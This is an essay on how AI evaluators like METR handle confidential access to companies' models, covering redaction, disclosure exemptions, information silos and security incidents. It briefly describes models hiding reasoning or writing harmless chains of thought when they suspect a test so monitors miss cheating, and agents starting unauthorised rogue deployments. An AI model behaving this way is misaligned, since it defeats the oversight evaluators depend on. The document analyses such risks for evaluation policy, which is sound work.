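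METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report with Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, includes a similar redaction statement. METR and Redwood also said they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. A redaction statement does not cover criticism that an evaluator softened or never wrote down. METR and Redwood deserve credit for admitting the pressure, but readers still cannot tell which sentences it affected.

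### Exempting a subject, a recipient or a date

A company that wants to let safety findings out can exempt them by subject, by recipient or by delay.

An exemption by subject would let employees share a class of information with anyone. For example, a company might let staff say which published monitoring methods had failed on its models. They could then discuss those failures with friends over lunch or answer an academic's email. But spies could learn the same things, and employees would have to judge whether each fact belonged to the exempt class. This kind of exemption is safest for subjects that are easy to recognize and reveal little about training, such as the results of a published test on a released model.

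An exemption by recipient would let employees discuss most subjects, but only with named people. Anthropic's agreement with METR is mainly of this kind. An employee who talks to METR does not have to work out whether the questioner is a spy, because Anthropic has already approved the team, and has to make fewer judgments about what information can be shared. The drawback is that others do not get the knowledge until the recipient publishes it.

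An exemption by delay would let people share information after a set period. Computer security researchers often report software flaws privately, then publish them after an agreed time to give the maker a chance to fix them first. In OpenAI's pilot, the public summary came ten weeks after testing ended, and OpenAI said it had by then fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards. The effect was similar, though neither side is reported to have set the date to allow time for fixes.

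Delay helps only if the secret loses value faster than the safety finding does. Let S be the harm from revealing the secret today and B the good from sharing the finding today. Suppose the first halves every h months and the second every g months. After t months, sharing does more good than harm when

B × 2^(−t/g) > S × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose, with invented figures, that S is four times B, and that the secret loses half its value every six months while the finding loses half every twelve. The two would then be equal after 24 months, when the finding has lost three quarters of its value. If the finding lost value at least as fast as the secret, no delay would be long enough. This suggests using delay for general lessons, such as the discovery that rewarding tidy reasoning teaches models to hide things, because they may stay useful for years. A flaw found in only one model may not matter to anyone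 once the company retires that model.

### The case of a less readable architecture

Findings that cannot be explained without revealing a trade secret are the hardest to exempt. For example, a developer might build a recurrent model, which repeats some of its layers before writing each word, and find that the model's reasoning has become less readable. The press reports on OpenAI's Astra raised a similar issue.

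If findings about monitorability were exempt, an employee could tell a friend that the model's reasoning had become harder to read. The friend would ask why, and answering would mean describing the architecture. Delaying disclosure by two years would protect the design, but outside advice is most useful early, and by then the company would probably have released the model and perhaps built others like it. Exempting particular recipients looks best, since METR could study the design without making it public, but Anthropic's terms normally withhold architecture from METR too.

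An evaluator can measure the effect without knowing the design. METR could give an old model and a new one the same tasks, some of which tempt them to cheat, and have a monitor read their chains of thought. If the monitor caught 90% of the cheating by the old model and 70% by the new one, METR could publish those numbers without mentioning layers. Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI, including the claim that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Apollo's report should therefore give some idea of how much a company will let an evaluator publish on this subject.

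Publishing the effect would still give competitors a hint. Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 20% chance that the company uses recurrence. It expects a drop in detection this large 80% of the time if the company does, and 20% of the time if it does not, since training can also make reasoning less readable. After reading the report, the competitor should put the chance of recurrence at

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

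These figures are invented, but a rise from 20% to 50% could persuade a competitor to put more people on the idea, which would be a real loss to the company. The competitor would still have to work out the design itself, so the report would reveal much less than the design would.

The evaluator, however, may need to know the design to interpret the result, partly because test results from one model may be a poor guide to the next. By the earlier formula, a model with 100 layers that runs a block of 50 of them twice has a depth of 150 between written words. If the company later runs the block ten times, the depth rises to 550. An evaluator who had tested only the first version, and did not know that it looped, would have no reason to expect the increase. Knowing the design would also help the evaluator find the cause of a drop in detection. The company may have to change the architecture if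 recurrence is responsible, but if the training rewards are, it can change those.

Knowing the model's design would also help METR choose its tests. A model that can plan at length without writing might write down harmless reasoning whenever it suspects a test. The monitor would then miss the few cases in which the model cheated, and METR might miss them too. An evaluator who knew the model could do this would trust a reassuring result less and look for other evidence, for example inside the model.

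Anthropic's worry about evaluators who work for several companies is reasonable, since an evaluator who moves to a competitor cannot forget an architectural idea. METR's internal separation makes a leak less likely but does not rule one out. But Anthropic already trusts the same six people with much of what its own risk assessors see, and its redaction rights are enough to keep architecture out of anything METR publishes. Withholding the architecture from the team therefore adds protection only against a leak by one of them.

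Anthropic says it may share architecture when the stakes justify it, which could cover this case. But Anthropic decides when the stakes are high enough, and METR cannot ask for a design it does not know about. A rule agreed in advance would avoid both problems. If detection on an agreed test fell by more than a set amount from one model to the next, one or two members of the METR team could examine the architecture under stricter conditions. METR could then publish whether the design explained the fall and whether METR expected the next model to be worse. For smaller changes, Anthropic could give METR a measure of depth, such as the upper bound that OpenAI's chief scientist gave for Astra. METR would have to trust that number unless someone on its team could check it.

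### Six evaluators and everyone else

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of established process. He expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, leaving some things unreviewed.

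The Hugging Face investigation supports him. OpenAI first planned two days for it, but it grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A permanent team has more time, and staff who know where the problems are can save it a lot of reading. METR can probably also afford to grow, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But more money would not help unless Anthropic admitted more people.

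The companies also choose their evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access and know "that it comes at a cost". Critics including David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, doubt METR's independence from Anthropic because METR comes from the AI safety movement, with which Anthropic has ties. METR says it takes no money from the large AI companies, though it gets free access to their models. Anthropic wants evaluators who do not depend on it financially, yet it is paying Accenture directly for the first phase of their work together. It says a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this work.

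METR has already shown that it will criticize Anthropic. In May 2026 it published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In a revised version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Five months after the original review, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator, so METR did not lose its place by criticizing the company. One case is limited reassurance, because Anthropic entered the agreement voluntarily and no law obliges it to continue. A more serious criticism, or one just before a major release, would be a harder test of the arrangement.

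METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The first review came out five days after the announcement, so the new access may have contributed little to it.

Other outside researchers gain nothing directly from these arrangements. A researcher at Redwood or in Montreal can read METR's reports, which are better than rumour because METR can check what it hears and the reports are public. But they mostly concern how dangerous a company's models are and how well it manages the risks. METR's redaction statement covers only information that is important to METR's own conclusions, and a detail that makes no difference to the overall risk may still be what another researcher needs to avoid repeating a failed experiment.

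An embedded team could even reduce informal sharing. Once staff have an approved person to tell, managers may be less willing to excuse staff who tell anyone else, and cautious employees may feel that speaking to METR is enough. There is no evidence yet that this has happened. If it does, METR could offset some of the loss by collecting failed methods and general lessons from Anthropic's staff and asking the company to release them after a few months. The reported terms don't require METR or Anthropic to do this.

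## How METR restricts information among its own staff

AI companies share confidential information with METR on the understanding that it will stay secret, and METR protects it partly by withholding it from most of its own employees. METR (2026) described its rules in February, eight months before Anthropic announced that a METR team was working inside the company. Researchers at METR who are not on a particular evaluation are not supposed to know which company made the model, what the model can do, or when it will be tested.

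### Code names and practice questions

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". The levels apply to unreleased models and also to METR's funding, policy work and relations with companies. The names of Slack channels and documents include their level, so staff don't have to remember it, and nobody can share a document outside METR without first marking it.

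When a company gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR generates an animal code name for it, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers on that evaluation can send the model prompts or read its answers, and they work in a private copy of METR's code. They use the code name even with people who know which model it is, and call the company the "playful-panda lab", so someone who overhears them or breaks into a Slack channel learns less. METR lets more of its staff see its own methods and tests, and eventually publishes much of that work.

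New METR employees practise answering sensitive questions in one-to-one training. They also get standard replies, worked examples and guidance on difficult cases. Staff flag possible lapses in a dedicated Slack channel, and METR logs slips and near misses and reviews them afterwards.

The researchers OpenAI dismissed asked the company for clear rules like these. METR's written examples let staff check doubtful cases in advance, and the log may encourage them to admit small mistakes in time to limit the harm. METR has not said how many slips the log contains or whether staff can be fired for one.

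The restrictions probably also make it harder to compare models, as compartments do inside a company. A researcher who isn't on an evaluation can't read its transcripts and may not know the evaluation exists. Some people at METR must be able to compare models, because its Frontier Risk Report drew on private evidence from four companies.

### What a denial gives away

METR warns its staff about several ways they could accidentally reveal a secret. The name of a calendar event may appear on the display outside a meeting room, and colleagues next door may overhear a conversation through a thin wall. An employee's bets on a public prediction market may also reveal inside knowledge.

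Staff can also reveal information by confirming that METR does not have access to a model. Suppose a journalist knows that METR is testing an unreleased model from one of five companies and thinks each equally likely. If METR's staff truthfully rule out three of them, the chance for each of the other two rises from 20% to 50%. One more denial identifies the company.

METR also tells staff to base any comment about an AI company only on public information, and to say that they are doing so. Staff may make specific points, for example that a company's safety framework lacks something METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomy tasks. Except in official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, for example that no company has anything close to being able to do a certain task.

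This is stricter than the usual non-disclosure agreement, which normally covers only what the signer learned under it. A METR employee who had seen no unreleased models could say "nobody is close" without breaking a contract. But listeners know that METR tests unreleased models, so they might mistake a guess based on newspaper reports for inside information.

### A colleague's question

Suppose a university researcher asks a friend at METR whether any company has a model that can repair a failed training run without human help. She is deciding whether to spend a year building a test of that ability. The friend has just watched playful-panda fail at the task, and METR has published results in which the best public model succeeded in two of ten attempts. The table shows some answers the friend might consider.

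| Answer | Under METR's rules | What the colleague learns |
|---|---|---|
| "No, nobody is close" | Staff should avoid it | METR has probably seen unreleased models fail |
| "We haven't had access to anything that might do it" | METR warns against such denials | Something about which models METR has not seen |
| "I can't discuss unreleased models" | Probably allowed | Nothing, if staff always say it |
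| "In our published tests the best public model managed two in ten, and I'm going only by public results" | Allowed | Something she could have looked up |

METR has not published its standard replies, so the third answer is a guess at what one might look like. It protects the secret only if staff also give it when they have nothing to hide. Say the colleague thinks there is a 30% chance that some company has such a model. Suppose METR's staff always refuse to answer when they know of one, but when they know of none, they refuse only one time in five and otherwise say no. After a refusal, she should put the chance at

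0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.68

If staff refuse to answer every time, the colleague learns nothing from a refusal and the chance stays at 30%. The friend therefore has to withhold even a reassuring "no", so the colleague must plan her year without knowing whether the test is urgent.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, has a slightly more open rule than METR's. Its *Information Hazard Policy* generally lets staff tell others that they are working on secret projects, but nothing more. If someone asks directly, they should explain that they are following a secrecy policy. This rule would suit METR less well. If a METR employee told a colleague that she had started a secret evaluation this week, the colleague might infer that a company was about to release a model.

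### Why evaluators accept such rules

An evaluator that leaked a company's information might never get access again. Apollo Research (2023) wrote, soon after it started, that a leak of a company's intellectual property could threaten Apollo's existence. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluation groups, for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI. They report that developers restrict access because of security concerns, which leaves evaluators without information they need. They propose safeguards, divided between developers and evaluators, based on principles such as need-to-know and access that expires. Google supported the project, and like any developer it benefits if evaluators accept strict controls. But the evaluators' own rules suggest that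 they share the companies' concern about security.

METR's report on two security incidents, METR (2026), published in August, gives more direct evidence. It sorts data into four categories, simplified for the report:

- published data
- unpublished results from public models, and the credentials for using those models
- results from private models, anything that includes a chain of thought hidden from ordinary users, and the credentials for such access
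- highly sensitive information, such as architectures, training processes, release dates and companies' internal incidents.

METR limits which of its own staff can access the last two. Many people at METR therefore can't see much of what an outsider would want to know about monitorability.

In March 2026 an attacker stole an API key, a code that lets a program use a company's models, from a METR researcher's personal cloud server. The researcher had been running AI agents on the server behind an app that was supposed to require a Google login, but a fault in the app's AI-written code had silently turned the login off. The attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use a lot of computing and it couldn't set a spending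 limit on the key. The researcher had no access to private models or companies' secrets, so the attacker could use only public models.

In May, a group of hackers, apparently after money and perhaps access to frontier models, began a sustained attack on METR. They probed its public systems and tried to trick staff into revealing their passwords. Meanwhile, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer, and someone had mistakenly included some data from private models in it. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered it, though they had probed that part of the site in passing. While METR worked out the scope of the attack, it turned off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data.

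The March theft is good evidence for limiting access, because the same mistake by someone with access to private models could have exposed those models. The May incident shows that such limits protect data only if people file it correctly. Neither incident involved an employee saying too much, so they support METR's limits on access better than its rules about conversation. METR's log presumably contains accidental spoken disclosures, but METR has not published any.

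METR showed the August report to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes of wording after their comments.

### From informal pilots to published assessments

METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, where its staff tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. They had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what they found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. They could not give GPT-4 extra training to see what else it could do, and they never tested the final version. METR later said it should not be considered to have "audited" either model, and called the work informal pilots or research collaborations.

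METR's access has since grown. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new weaknesses. METR also says that the Frontier Risk Report, unlike some earlier reports, did not need the four companies' approval to be published. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits after their comments.

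METR still gave up some independence in return for the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

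METR's freedom to publish still depends on the company and the project. In June 2026 METR still needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic gave up any such veto in October.

### Similar rules elsewhere

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body with about 100 staff, has rules similar to METR's. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI divides its staff into groups with listed members and gives each group different access on a need-to-know basis. It assigns a code name to each main AI company and a separate one to each round of pre-release testing. If METR and UK AISI were testing the same model, each would know it by a different code name, so their researchers could not informally compare odd results without first revealing which model they meant.

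UK AISI also keeps the details of its evaluation methods secret from the companies. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* says this is to prevent manipulation. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them. This is a good reason to hide the questions, but it also makes it harder for other researchers to check the tests.

Apollo Research keeps information about its projects secret unless there is a case for sharing it. In 2023 it had three levels, public, private and secret, and every new project began as secret. It wanted its internal software to show staff "model 1" in place of a company's name. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) still places new projects at the highest level. One reason is that Apollo studies dangerous abilities, and its findings could help someone cause harm.

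Redwood Research does not seem to have published a comparable policy, but some of its staff have worked under other organisations' rules. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, was a METR contractor, and METR's security policies cover contractors as well as employees.

### Researchers without an agreement

Researchers who join a confidential evaluation gain information but become less free to share what they know with friends. Those who haven't signed a confidentiality agreement may now learn little more from a well-informed friend at METR or UK AISI than from one inside a company. Hurel and colleagues report that strict limits on access have also constrained where and how independent researchers can run meaningful tests. These researchers may therefore be unable to find out for themselves what their friends can't tell them.

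Published work fills only part of the gap. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes that some results from tests of whether AI could help make biological weapons circulate only within trusted expert networks. The Forum is an industry body, but its caution is reasonable here because a detailed account of how a model helped could help an attacker. Still, a capable newcomer whom nobody in the network knows would not see the results.

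METR's exception for official communications partly gets around this. The university researcher's friend isn't allowed to tell her that nobody is close, but METR can publish a conclusion about several companies at once. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR judged that AI agents inside the four companies in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust. Readers learned something about unreleased models, but not which company's agents came closest.

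Such an answer takes longer than a reply from a friend and covers only the questions METR chooses to ask. But the university researcher can suggest a question without knowing any secrets. METR tentatively plans a similar assessment for late 2026, and she could ask METR to include the repair of failed training runs.
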